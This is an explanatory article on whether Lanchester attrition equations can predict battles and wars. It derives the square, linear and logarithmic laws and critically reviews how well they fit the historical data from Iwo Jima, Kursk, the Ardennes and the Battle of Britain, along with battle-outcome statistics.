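# Whether attrition models predict the outcome of wars fought with drones, precision weapons and AI

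## What an attrition model is and what counts as a prediction

An attrition model is a set of equations that gives each side's losses over time from the size of the two forces and the effectiveness of their weapons. An analyst can use it to calculate, from the starting strengths, which force runs out first and how much of the other remains. The best-known attrition models are named after Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who published them in the first months of the First World War. *Fractal Effects in Lanchester Models of Combat* (Perry, 2009) notes that they remain the combat mechanism in many military simulations, but also ranks them among the most misunderstood and misused models of combat.

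People have long disputed whether such equations can predict who wins. The dispute matters again because armies now fight with guided weapons, drones and artificial intelligence, and the effects of a weapon that rarely misses seem at first easier to calculate than those of a rifle. Precision here means a weapon's ability to hit the particular target it is aimed at, and autonomy means its ability to find, follow or strike a target without a person steering it. A weapon can have one without the other. An FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot steers through its onboard camera, is quite precise but may have no autonomy.

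### Where the equations came from

*Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916) collects articles that Lanchester wrote for the journal *Engineering* between September and December 1914. The book is about military aeroplanes, but in two chapters Lanchester explains why commanders try to concentrate their forces. He argued that the advantage of concentration depends on the weapon. A man with a sword can fight only the man in front of him, so a general who brings twice as many men to one part of the field still has about as many swords in action there as the enemy. Riflemen can all fire on the same few targets from a distance, so each man in the smaller force comes under heavier fire than each man in the larger one.

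Lanchester illustrated the difference with a numerical example. A Blue army of 1,000 fights a Red army of 1,000 that is split into two halves, and destroys one half before fighting the other. With swords, Blue loses about 500 men in the first fight and has 500 left to face Red's remaining 500. With rifles, Blue loses about 134 men in the first fight and 293 across both fights.

Lanchester expected readers to object that morale, leadership and luck make any such calculation ridiculous. He replied that military authorities and newspapers compared troop numbers all the time, and that anyone who finds a head count useful has already accepted arithmetic as a guide to war. This argument supports using the equations instead of a head count, but it doesn't show that either is enough to predict who will win a battle. Lanchester did not claim that it did, and he accepted that better tactics or "a hundred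 and one other extraneous causes" might change the result. On land, he thought, such causes often obscure the law's effect. He expected the law to hold better for fleets and best for aircraft, where he predicted that it would operate "with almost mathematical precision", other things being equal. Horwood, MacKay and Price later tested that prediction on data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow the law.

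Others had the same idea at about the same time. Two American naval officers, Jehu Chase in 1902 and Bradley Fiske in 1905, worked out versions for warships, though Chase's paper stayed secret until 1972. In Russia, Osipov (1995) derived the equations in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, apparently without knowing of Lanchester. A Russian military journal published the paper in five parts between June and October 1915, and the 1995 date is that of the English translation by Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm. Osipov went further than Lanchester by checking the equations against 38 battles of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

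### Two laws and a worked example

Let B be the number of Blue units still fighting and R the number of Red. Each Red unit puts r Blue units out of action per unit of time, and each Blue unit puts out b Red units. These two numbers are the attrition coefficients. If everyone can see and shoot at the enemy, the rates at which the two forces change are

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

Blue's losses depend on how many Reds are shooting. They do not depend on how many Blues there are to hit, because a rifleman who always has a target in view scores at the same rate whether he faces 700 of them or 70. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dB/dR = rR/bB, or bB dB = rR dR. Integrating both sides gives

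bB² − rR² = constant.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) explains that the constant keeps its sign for the whole battle, so if it is positive at the start, Blue can never reach zero and Red must. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is Lanchester's square law.

The number of soldiers is squared because an extra soldier adds a rifle and also gives the enemy one more target over which to spread its fire. A better weapon only adds firepower. Lanchester's own example is a machine-gunner who does the work of sixteen riflemen. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 such gunners, rather than the 62 or 63 you would get by dividing by sixteen, because each gunner draws the fire that the enemy would have spread over four men. He therefore lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman, and firing at sixteen times the effect, he does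 as much in that time as four riflemen do in theirs.

Now suppose that neither side can see individual enemies and each fires into an area where it knows the other to be. A shell finds a victim more often when the area holds more of them, so losses depend on the product of the two forces:

dB/dt = −rRB and dR/dt = −bBR.

Here r is the share of the Blue force that one Red unit puts out of action per unit of time, and it falls as Blue spreads over more ground. Division gives dB/dR = r/b, and integration gives

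bB − rR = constant.

Fighting strength is now effectiveness times numbers, without the square, which is called the linear law. The law also applies to Lanchester's swordsmen, for a different reason: in a line of duels, the two sides' losses stay in a fixed ratio whatever their total numbers.

If 1,000 Blue units fight 700 Red units of equal quality until Red is destroyed, Blue keeps √(1,000² − 700²), or about 714, units under the square law and 300 under the linear law. To make up for their smaller numbers and force a draw, Red's units would each have to be about 2.04 times as effective as Blue's under the square law and 1.43 times under the linear law.

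Which law applies does not depend on the weapon alone. In another of Lanchester's examples, 100 men with machine guns face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire at areas, the riflemen lose sixteen men for each gunner, so the gunners lose only 75 men in killing all 1,200. If the riflemen rush to close range, where every man is a separate target, they can lose half their number on the way and still win, because their fighting strength is then 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000. Force employment, meaning how an army uses dispersal, cover, concealment and movement combined with fire, can change which law applies during a battle.

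It is tempting to conclude that precision weapons, which strike individual targets, must put armies under the square law. Perry explains why this does not follow. Aimed fire produces the linear law when targets are so few or so well hidden that an attacker finds them at a rate proportional to the number present. Fire into an area produces the square law if the survivors keep closing up, so that the area they occupy shrinks with them. What counts is whether a shooter's score falls as targets grow scarce. A drone pilot who spends most of each flight searching is in that position, however accurately the drone strikes at the end. (Volleys of missiles that a defender can partly shoot down need different equations again, known as a salvo model.)

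### The general form

Analysts who compare the laws usually write them as cases of one formula, which Jerome Bracken proposed in 1995 for a study of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45:

dB/dt = −r·R^p·B^q and dR/dt = −b·B^p·R^q.

The exponent p measures how strongly a side's losses grow with the number of enemies shooting, and q measures how strongly they grow with its own numbers. Dividing and integrating as before shows that bB^α − rR^α stays constant, where α = 1 + p − q. When α is zero, the integration yields logarithms instead of powers, which gives the third law its name.

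| Law | p | q | Blue's losses per unit of time | What stays constant | Blue losses for each Red loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | rR | bB² − rR² | (r/b) × (R/B) |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | rRB | bB − rR | r/b |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | rB | b ln B − r ln R | (r/b) × (B/R) |

Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's. With equal coefficients, forces of 1,000 and 700 shrink in proportion, to 500 and 350 and so on, and neither destroys the other. It is hard to see how soldiers could fight in a way that produces this. The law came from battle data rather than from a theory of how soldiers fight, as Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) recount in *Putting the art before the force*. People have speculated about its meaning ever since.

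The last column of the table can be used to tell the laws apart. Under the square law, an army's losses per enemy loss should fall as the army grows relative to its enemy. They should stay level under the linear law and rise under the logarithmic law.

### What has to hold for the sums to work

The worked example holds only if the coefficients stay constant, every unit can engage, neither side receives reinforcements or withdraws, and the fight goes on to the finish.

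Constant coefficients are the least realistic of these, since an army's effectiveness changes with terrain, fatigue, weather, supplies and surprise. Large simulations stopped using them long ago. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver write in *Combat Modeling Issues* that the US Defense Department's models let the coefficients vary with terrain, the defender's preparations, exposed flanks and tactics, and that arguments about the plain Lanchester equations are largely irrelevant to such models. Varying the coefficients answers the criticism that the models are crude, but someone has to supply a value for each coefficient, and the forecast depends on how accurate those guesses are.

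The equations leave out geography, so they assume that every unit on one side can always reach the other side. Lanchester knew that real battles are not like this, and Perry points out that he analysed Trafalgar as a set of smaller fights at different places and times, applying the square law within each. Most later users have applied the law to whole armies instead. One of Osipov's exercises gives an idea of the error this can cause. Two sides have 3,000 riflemen each, and one of them commits its men in three batches of 1,000. By the end, that side has lost 682 men and its opponent 396. If both had committed everyone at once, each would have lost 640.

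Reinforcement undoes the result more thoroughly, because once fresh troops arrive, bB² − rR² no longer stays constant and the initial strengths no longer determine who wins. This may not matter in a battle of a few hours, but over a war of several years, new recruits and equipment can easily exceed the armies that began it.

The square-law equations do not stop the battle when one side has been wiped out. Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021) show in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* that, if the equations are left to run, the losing army's size becomes negative and the winning army grows without limit. The analyst must add a stopping rule, and real armies usually stop fighting well before their numbers reach zero. Osipov estimated from the battles he studied that an army gives up after losing about 20 per cent of its men, though his translators remark that later research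 has ruled out any such fixed figure.

If the 700 give up at 20 per cent losses, Blue has about 908 men left under the square law and 860 under the linear law. The two results differ by about 48 men, whereas in a fight to annihilation they were 714 and 300. Real battles rarely run to annihilation, which is one reason why it is hard to tell from them which law fits better. A stopping rule can also reverse the result. If the 1,000 give up at 10 per cent losses and the 700 at 30 per cent, the 700 win under the square law, even though that law gives them less than half their enemy's fighting strength.

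Defining a "unit" is also difficult, because armies mix infantry, tanks and guns. Planners often convert these to a common scale, for instance by scoring a tank as 30 soldiers, so that 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks make 1,600 units. MacKay shows that squaring this total is a mistake, because it squares quality along with numbers. The correct strength of a mixed force is the square of the actual number of soldiers and tanks, here 1,020, times their average effectiveness. That gives 1,632,000 rather than 2,560,000, so the common shortcut overstates the force's strength by more than half.

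The equations may still hold when one of their assumptions is false. Davis and colleagues compare them with the ideal gas law, which teachers derive by treating molecules as tiny billiard balls, but which holds for gases whose molecules are not like that. The losses in a large battle might likewise average out to a simple pattern even if no single firefight resembles the model. Davis and colleagues add that nobody yet knows when this happens, so it is an empirical question.

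### Four things a model might predict

People who ask whether attrition models "work" often have different questions in mind, and evidence on one may be of little use in answering the others.

The loss rate is the number of units a side loses per day or per month. Calculating it requires the actual values of the coefficients. In the square-law example, if each unit puts a tenth of an enemy unit out of action per day, the battle lasts about 8.7 days. If each puts out a twentieth, it lasts about 17.3 days. Blue ends with 714 survivors in both cases, so an analyst can misjudge the pace of a battle by a factor of two and still predict the winner correctly.

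The exchange ratio is the number of units one side loses for each enemy unit lost. It depends on the ratio of the coefficients, rather than their individual values, and on the choice of law. At the start of the same battle, Blue loses 0.7 units for each Red unit lost under the square law, one under the linear law and about 1.43 under the logarithmic law.

To predict the winner of a battle, one needs to know the exchange ratio and the point at which each side will give up, and the equations do not supply the second. A crude benchmark is to always pick the larger army, which won 28 of the 38 battles in Osipov's list, or about three in four. A model improves on this rule only if it picks the winner more often.

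The outcome of a war is the prediction furthest from what the equations calculate. Perry, following a standard textbook by James Taylor, lists the questions that Lanchester models can help answer: how the forces change over time, who will win the fight, how many will survive, how long it will last and how the starting conditions affect the result. The list does not include who will win the war, which depends on recruitment, industrial production, allies, money, each government's aims and what its population will tolerate. An analyst could get the exchange ratio right for every month of a war and still not know which government would stop fighting first.

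### Fit and forecast

A fit is agreement between a model and the data used to set its coefficients. A forecast is a statement about an outcome made before the outcome is known. Most of the evidence for and against attrition models consists of fits, and a good fit is easy to mistake for a successful forecast.

An attrition law that fits the result of a battle may still be wrong, because different laws can fit the same numbers. Suppose a historian knows only that 1,000 men fought 700, and that 714 of the 1,000 were left when the last of the 700 fell. The square law fits this perfectly if the men on both sides were equally effective, and so does the linear law if each of the 1,000 was about 2.45 times as effective as his opponent. Since nobody measured effectiveness separately, the historian can't tell which law is right. Pincombe and colleagues make the same point about the older historical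 records, which give only strengths at the beginning and the end. Comparing many battles helps only if one makes what they call the "astounding assumption" that everything except the size of the forces stayed equal.

For each of his 38 battles, Osipov calculated the larger army's casualties from the two armies' strengths and the smaller army's known casualties. Over all the battles, the square law gave 495,000 killed and wounded, against a true figure of 603,000. A formula he derived from an exponent of 3/2 instead of 2 gave 599,000. This close match is weak evidence that the formula can predict casualties, because he preferred the exponent for its fit to these same battles and because the smaller army's losses, half of what he needed to know, were an input. The total also hides large errors in individual battles. By his own figures, the typical (root-mean-square) error for one battle was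 nearly 9,000 men, when the average loss was about 16,000.

Austerlitz, in 1805, was among the battles that the formulas fit worst. They put the losses of the larger, Allied army at about 11,000, but it lost 27,000. Osipov then read an account of the battle and learned that Napoleon had met the Allies in separate groups and outnumbered each one. He recalculated the battle as three fights and got an Allied loss of 21,000. This is a reasonable explanation of the battle, and it fits Lanchester's argument about divided forces. But nobody could have used it as a forecast, because it required knowing beforehand that Napoleon would succeed in fighting the Allies separately. Osipov himself concluded that no theory could predict the casualties of individual battles.

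The general form has the same problem when analysts choose its exponents after the battle. Researchers disagree about how well any of the laws fits real battles, and MacKay observes that studies of different battles have produced an enormous variety of best values for the exponents p and q. Because the values vary too much to be carried forward to a battle not yet fought, he judges models of this type to be of little use for predicting a particular battle in advance. To make a true forecast, someone would have to fix the law, the coefficients, the reinforcements and the breaking points before the fighting began.

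## Fits to daily records of single battles

Most tests of attrition models compare calculated and recorded losses day by day in a single battle. Daily records help because laws that match at the start and end of a battle give different curves in between. Such records rarely survive for both sides, so the published fits repeatedly use the same few battles: Iwo Jima, the Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea, the Ardennes, Kursk and the Battle of Britain.

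### How a fit is made

The analyst starts with a table of each side's daily strength and casualties. He picks trial values for the coefficients r and b and the exponents p and q of the general form, and uses them to calculate each day's losses from that day's strengths. He then squares the differences between the recorded and calculated losses and adds them up. The best fit is the set of values that makes this sum smallest.

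One way to find the best-fitting parameters is to try every combination on a grid of values, which works only if the best values lie inside the grid. Another is to take logarithms of both sides of the equation, which turns the exponents into slopes in a linear equation that ordinary regression can estimate. This is quick, but it minimises errors in the logarithm of losses rather than in the losses themselves, and the parameters that minimise one can be quite different from those that minimise the other.

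The usual measure of success is R², which compares the model's errors with those of a very simple guess, namely that losses were the same every day:

R² = 1 − Σ(recorded − calculated)² / Σ(recorded − average)².

R² is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a model that predicts no better than the average, and negative for one that does worse. An R² of 0.1 means that the model's squared errors are only 10 per cent smaller than if the analyst had used the average instead.

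### Iwo Jima, with records from one side

The best-known success of the square law comes from J. H. Engel's 1954 paper on the American capture of the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. The Americans began with 54,000 men, added 19,000 within a week and recorded their casualties daily. Engel had only two figures for the Japanese, about 21,500 men at the start and practically none at the end.

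Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data*, retraced Engel's calculation. Engel divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths, which gave 0.0106 Japanese put out of action per American per day. He used this coefficient to calculate the Japanese strength for each day, then divided the total American losses by the sum of those strengths to get the other coefficient, 0.0544. By these figures, a Japanese soldier, usually firing from a cave or bunker, was about five times as effective as an American. Engel plotted the calculated American strength against the recorded one and judged by eye that they matched.

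Engel's curve closely matches the daily record, with an R² of 0.9937 by Stymfal's calculation. Stymfal then simulated more than three billion battles with other coefficients and exponents. The best version of the square law reached an R² of 0.9944. Letting the exponents vary raised this only to 0.9946, at p = 1.05 and q = 0, which is very close to the square law.

This is less convincing because other laws also fit well. The linear law scored 0.90 and the logarithmic law 0.94, even though American losses under the logarithmic law do not depend on the Japanese force. A wide range of other exponent pairs scored above 0.99. Stymfal attributes this to the missing Japanese records. Since nobody knows how the Japanese force declined, an analyst can pair each law with whatever decline suits it.

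Another problem is that these scores measure how well a model fits the number of Americans still in action, not the number lost each day. Strength changes slowly, and its biggest jumps come from reinforcements, whose dates and sizes the analyst enters by hand. Suppose we assume that the Americans lost 580 men every day, their average for the battle, and add the reinforcements on the right dates. This schedule contains no theory of combat, yet it scores about 0.91 on Stymfal's measure, slightly more than the linear law, and zero by definition on daily losses.

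Engel's fit drops from 0.99 to about 0.68 when scored on daily losses. A straight line through those losses does just as well, at 0.69. American losses fell fairly steadily during the battle. The square law predicts this when the enemy is shrinking, but so do many other explanations. The test also isn't very sensitive to the data. R. W. Samz reworked it in 1972 with a different timetable for the landings, and the square law fitted as well as before.

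Iwo Jima was about as favourable a case for an attrition model as a real battle can be. Stymfal points out that it was a fight to the death, the attacker and defender never switched roles, and neither side made a decisive manoeuvre.

### The Ardennes and Kursk, with records from both sides

Analysts could run a fairer test once historians had compiled daily records for both sides in two larger battles, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the southern half of the battle of Kursk between German and Soviet armies in July 1943.

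Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, combined men and weapons into one figure for each side, counting a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40. MacKay objects to this kind of conversion, but most later studies kept it so that their results would be comparable. Bracken used ten of the 33 recorded days and searched a grid of parameter values. He also tried a tactical factor, which multiplies one side's losses and divides the other's according to who is attacking. With only combat troops counted and the factor included, the best exponents were p = 1 and q = 1, which is the linear law. Without the factor they were 1.3 and 0.7. When he also counted supply and support troops, they were 0.8 and 1.2 with the factor, and 1.2 and 0.8 without it. He concluded that the linear law fitted best and that the attacker had an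 advantage.

Other researchers later got different results from the same campaign. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and estimated the exponents by regression on logarithms. He concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Stymfal reports his best values as p = 0 and q = 3, which would mean that an army's losses rise with the cube of its own size and do not depend on the enemy's size. Dean Hartley, also using the whole campaign, found a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, returned to the square law and improved its fit with a tactical factor and a "shift time", a date on which the equations switch between attack and defence.

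The records from Kursk give different values of p and q depending on the fitting method. They cover 15 days, of which analysts usually drop the first because the main fighting had not started. Turker Turkes tried 39 models on them in his 2000 master's thesis. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) repeated two of his methods and added a more thorough search. For the same armies on the same 14 days, the grid search gave p = 0.1 and q = 2.0, with a fit score of 0.09; regression on logarithms gave 5.75 and 3.34, with a score of 0.11; and the thorough search gave 5.70 and 1.25, with a score of 0.24.

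Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, calculated the fit across a wide range of exponents and found that many different combinations fitted about equally well, which explained why researchers kept disagreeing. No law with constant coefficients fitted very well, and none of the three basic laws was consistently better than the others. Pincombe and colleagues give the scores as around 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk, with little difference between the three laws. Lucas and Turkes concluded that the choice of law does not matter, since the right coefficients make them all give about the same result.

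### Why the data cannot tell one exponent from another

Force sizes varied little from day to day in the campaign records, which makes it hard to see how strongly losses depend on them. In Dinges's figures for Kursk, the Germans had between about 294,000 and 307,000 combat troops from the second day onwards, a range of 4 per cent, while their daily losses ranged from 949 to 6,192.

Suppose German losses are proportional to German numbers raised to the power q. The 4 per cent change in numbers then has no effect on losses if q is 0, changes them by 4 per cent if q is 1, and changes them by about 8 per cent if q is 2. The actual losses varied more than sixfold for other reasons, so nobody could detect a difference of 4 per cent between one law and the next. For the change in numbers alone to explain the change in losses, q would have to be nearly 50.

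The odd exponents that Turkes found probably have a similar cause. Soviet strength, in Bracken's units, fell by about 22 per cent from the second day to the last, while German losses fell by much more. A regression can connect the two only by making losses extremely sensitive to enemy numbers. With p = 5.75, a 22 per cent fall in Soviet strength cuts German losses to about a quarter, which roughly matches the recorded fall. But the same exponent implies that an army twice as large would have inflicted over 50 times the losses. Such a fit may be adequate for the days it came from but give absurd results for a battle of a different size.

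The coefficients make the problem hard to see, because when an analyst changes the exponents, the regression changes the coefficients to compensate, and the calculated losses still end up in about the right range. In the fits to Kursk, the coefficient for Soviet losses was about 0.03 under the square law and about 10⁻⁴⁷ with the exponents from Turkes's regression.

The two armies' strengths also tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.69 in Dinges's data. When both shrink at once, the records cannot show whether losses fell because there were fewer enemies shooting or because there were fewer targets to hit. Pincombe and colleagues used ratios to try to avoid this problem. As the Soviet force grew relative to the German one, the Soviets lost more men for each German loss (a correlation of 0.70). The logarithmic law predicts this pattern, and the square law predicts the opposite.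 They also considered L. R. Speight's suggestion that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses. Large forces would then suffer heavy losses because they were sent where heavy losses were expected, not because of their size. Pincombe and colleagues doubted that this alone could produce their result, but it is a serious problem for any test of this kind because commanders do not choose troop numbers at random.

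### Counting only the units that fought

The equations assume that every unit is in action, but a division in reserve cannot shoot at anyone. The Kursk records show which units fought each day, so Dinges could check whether leaving out the others changed the fit. He fitted the laws to all combat units, to units in contact with the enemy, and to units that actually fought, using Bracken's weights. The table gives the R² for each.

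| Forces counted | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law | Best exponents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combat units | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.24 (p = 5.70, q = 1.25) |
| Units in contact | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 (p = −0.35, q = 1.00) |
| Units that fought | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.58 (p = 0.40, q = 1.40) |

The fit improves greatly when only the men fighting are counted, and the exponents become believable. One reason is that the number of men fighting varied much more than the size of the army, which makes the exponents easier to estimate. The Soviets had between about 38,000 and 253,000 men in action on a given day. Lucas and Dinges (2004) published the result in a journal article, *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk*, with fits of 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law.

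This is the best evidence in the Kursk data that the equations describe something real, but it is weaker than it looks because a unit counts as engaged only if it was fighting. The number of engaged men is therefore partly a measure of how much fighting took place that day, and almost any theory would predict that losses rise with it. The logarithmic law, which leaves out the size of the enemy force, fits nearly as well as the linear law, and German losses had a correlation of only 0.17 with the number of Soviets in action. To predict losses, a planner would also have to know in advance which units would fight on which day.

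For the journal scores, Dinges used a computer to search for the weights that gave the best fit, with a minimum of 1 for each type of weapon. For the linear law, the best weights were 1 for tanks, personnel carriers and artillery alike, so a tank counted the same as a rifleman, which is strange for a battle famous for its tanks. The linear law still scored 0.55 with Bracken's weights, so the choice of weights made little difference.

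Pincombe and colleagues found a more basic problem with the standard laws, which all use the number of soldiers to stand for the amount of fire. For most of the battle of Kursk, the amount the Germans fired had no relation to how many Germans were fighting. When the researchers multiplied the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day by the number of Soviets in action, the product had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. This is the pattern the linear law predicts if one counts shots instead of soldiers.

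### Coefficients that change during the battle

Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law on American casualties in the Inchon–Seoul campaign of 1950. They used ordinary regression and two statistical criteria that penalise a model for each extra parameter. A square law with a single constant coefficient did not fit the data. The fit improved when they treated the campaign as three separate battles of six or seven days each and let the coefficient change between them. They concluded that the square law was not a proven law of attrition but had not been disproved either.

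Lucas and Dinges divided Kursk into four phases from the German point of view: the attack on prepared defences, the attack on hastily built ones, the defence against the Soviet counterattack, and the withdrawal. With separate coefficients for each phase, R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. Using each side's average loss in each phase, without the equations, also gave about 0.8, so the number of men adds practically nothing once the analyst knows what kind of fighting is going on. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) treats tanks and artillery as separate causes of tank losses, and its fit also improves when the battle is split into stages.

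Splitting a battle into phases will improve almost any fit, because each new phase adds coefficients. The 14 days at Kursk provide 28 daily loss figures, and a model with four phases and one coefficient for each side in each phase fits eight parameters to them. The historian also chooses the phase boundaries after the battle. A forecaster would have to guess when the attack would stall and the counterattack begin, which is much of what the model is meant to predict.

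No single Lanchester law described both sides' losses in the Battle of Britain. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, used daily figures for sorties and losses from 14 August to 30 October 1940. Over the whole period, British losses were roughly proportional to the number of German sorties to the power 1.2, which is close to the square law. German losses were roughly proportional to the number of German sorties to the power 0.9, which is close to the logarithmic law. The number of British sorties appears in neither formula. They also found that the battle fell into two phases, with losses per sortie much lower after 15 September and generally worse fits in the second phase.

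This makes some sense, because the Germans decided how large each day's attack would be and the British responded to it. A symmetrical equation does not distinguish the side that chooses the time and scale of the fighting from the side that reacts.

### Have the equations failed?

Christopher Lawrence, who managed the construction of both the Ardennes and Kursk databases, thinks the question is closed. In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed…*, he lists nine tests since 1975, from a study of sixty Second World War engagements to Lucas and Dinges's work on Kursk. He writes that none established the square law and none really established the linear law. He adds that no test on real combat data has shown that the equations apply to ground combat.

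Lawrence also has an interest in the result, because the Dupuy Institute builds its own combat models using a different approach, which its founder, Trevor Dupuy, developed from historical battles. But people outside the institute ran eight of the nine tests, and several of them had hoped to find a law that worked. Still, "nine separate and independent tests" overstates the evidence. Five of the nine use Kursk and three use the Ardennes, with one using both, so the tests cover only four sets of data. Lawrence's list omits Engel's paper because it was published before his starting date. He also counts Dinges's test as a failure, although Dinges thought that the linear law fitted the engaged forces at Kursk very well.

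MacKay accepts that the fits are poor but says one should expect this. The equations describe a continuous battle in which everyone fights everyone else, and nobody keeps accurate daily records during such fighting. Good records, where they exist, are more likely to describe many small engagements at different places and times. Fitting the equations to the totals for a whole front therefore tests them on a kind of fighting they were not meant to describe.

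There is some evidence that attrition laws fit better when the forces counted are actually fighting. The fits to Kursk improved when Dinges left out units that were not fighting, and the square law did best on Iwo Jima, a small island where the fighting hardly stopped for a month. Bracken similarly argued that one should expect the linear law if a campaign consists of small engagements in which the larger army does not usually have the advantage locally.

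MacKay's defense of the equations also limits their use. If they hold only in battles that nobody can record, nobody can confirm them, and a planner has no reason to trust them for a campaign, which is where planners most want to use them. MacKay does not claim otherwise. He values the equations for making people think about the conditions under which forces meet, and he and Lawrence hardly disagree about forecasting. Lawrence has good grounds for saying that the equations fail to describe whole campaigns, but the tests provide much less evidence about single continuous firefights, for which hardly anyone has data.

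### A recent model with very high scores

In December 2025, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, reported much better results for Kursk and Iwo Jima. They borrowed a principle from physics, according to which a moving body follows the path that makes a certain quantity, the action, as small as possible. They treated an army's strength like the position of such a body and derived a formula for how it changes:

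strength tomorrow = strength today / cosh ω,

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine and ω is a number that the analyst estimates from the preceding days. If ω stays the same from one day to the next, the army loses the same percentage of its strength tomorrow as it lost today. The enemy's strength does not appear in the formula. Although Liang and colleagues present the model as an extension of the square law, in practice it works like the logarithmic law with a coefficient that the analyst updates every day.

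The reported R² is 0.98 for the German army at Kursk, 0.24 to 0.37 for the Soviet army, and 0.93 to 0.96 for the Americans on Iwo Jima, depending on how many past days were used to estimate ω. The square law, updated in the same way, had negative R² values for both armies at Kursk.

Liang and colleagues calculated R² from the daily change in strength, which is a harder test than Stymfal's use of remaining strength. But they define the change as today's strength minus tomorrow's, so it includes reinforcements as well as losses, and they adjusted the predictions for reinforcements they already knew about. This matters a great deal for the German figure. In Dinges's table, which draws on the same US Army report, about 15,600 men joined the German force on the fifth day, several times as many as it lost on any day of the battle. From the third day on, that one arrival accounts for about four-fifths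 of the variation in the daily changes, so a model given it as an input has most of its score before it predicts any losses.

The simplest possible replacement for the physics, a rule that tomorrow's losses will equal today's, fits the manpower in Dinges's table practically as well as the least-action model does. With arrivals known, the rule scores about 0.97 for the Germans and 0.33 for the Soviets. On losses alone, without arrivals, it scores about 0.41 and 0.04. Liang and colleagues compared their model only with the square law, which fits Kursk very poorly.

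The average error in German strength, about 0.14 per cent, also makes the fit look closer than it is. It equals roughly 400 men, in an army that was losing about 2,300 a day.

The model has one advantage over the other fits, because Liang and colleagues estimated ω only from earlier days and then predicted the next day's losses. They did not hold back a whole battle, or even the second half of one, as a test. Each prediction covers only one day and starts from the true strength on the previous day, so errors never build up. Over a single day, the assumption that tomorrow will be like today is hard to beat, but it fails on the days that matter most. On 12 July, when the Soviets counterattacked at Prokhorovka, they lost 19,422 men, after losing 7,754 the day before.

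## Whether numbers and quality predict the winner across many battles

Only a few battles have daily records, but historians know the starting strengths, total losses and winner of many hundreds. That is enough to check whether the larger army usually won and whether anything else known beforehand would have predicted the winner better, but not to trace how losses built up during a battle.

### How often the larger army won

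Most of the statistics come from one set of data on 601 battles between 1600 and 1973, which Trevor Dupuy's Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) compiled for the US Army in 1983 and 1984. Most were short battles in Europe and North America between forces the size of a division or a corps. None came from the wars in Korea or Vietnam. The Dupuy Institute later published counts of winners from a revised version, and the table below uses them to show how often the larger army won. The table leaves out draws and treats the attacker as the larger side when numbers were equal.

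| Period | Battles | Won by the larger army | Won by the attacker when it had fewer men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1699 | 47 | 47% | 18 of 24 |
| 1700–1799 | 65 | 58% | 16 of 29 |
| 1800–1899 | 122 | 55% | 17 of 37 |
| 1900–1920 | 125 | 66% | 13 of 26 |
| 1937–1945 | 155 | 74% | 8 of 18 |
| 1967–1973 | 50 | 44% | 17 of 22 |
| All | 564 | 61% | 89 of 156 |

The larger army won 61 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in Osipov's 38 battles. The attacker won 65 per cent of the time, so attacking was a slightly better predictor of victory than having the larger army. The larger army won most often in the Second World War and least often in the battles of 1967–73, which come from the Arab–Israeli wars. That sudden drop probably reflects the particular armies involved more than the value of numbers.

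Knowing the size of the numerical advantage adds surprisingly little to predictions of who won. Helmbold and Khan (1986), in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, sorted the original HERO list by force ratio, the attacker's numbers divided by the defender's. Attackers won 47 per cent of battles when they had between one-third and two-thirds of the defender's numbers, 58 per cent when the sides were roughly equal, 63 per cent when they had between 1.5 and 3 times as many men, and 74 per cent when they had more than three times as many. This pattern is probably not due to chance, but it is weak, and Helmbold and Khan called force ratio an "unsatisfactory and inadequate predictor of victory". Grouped in this way, it accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in whether the attacker won. Picking the attacker every time would have given the right answer in 368 of 598 battles,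 and using the force ratio as well could have raised that to 370.

Extra troops may still help an army win, even if head counts are a poor guide to the winner. Commanders choose whether to attack, and a commander with the smaller army will usually do so only if he has some other advantage. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) gives this as one reason why attackers with fewer men won 54 per cent of the time, almost as often as attackers with more. If small armies attack only when they are better trained or better placed, a comparison across battles will hide much of the benefit of numbers. The statistics therefore show how well head counts predict winners, but not how much adding troops would change the result of a given battle.

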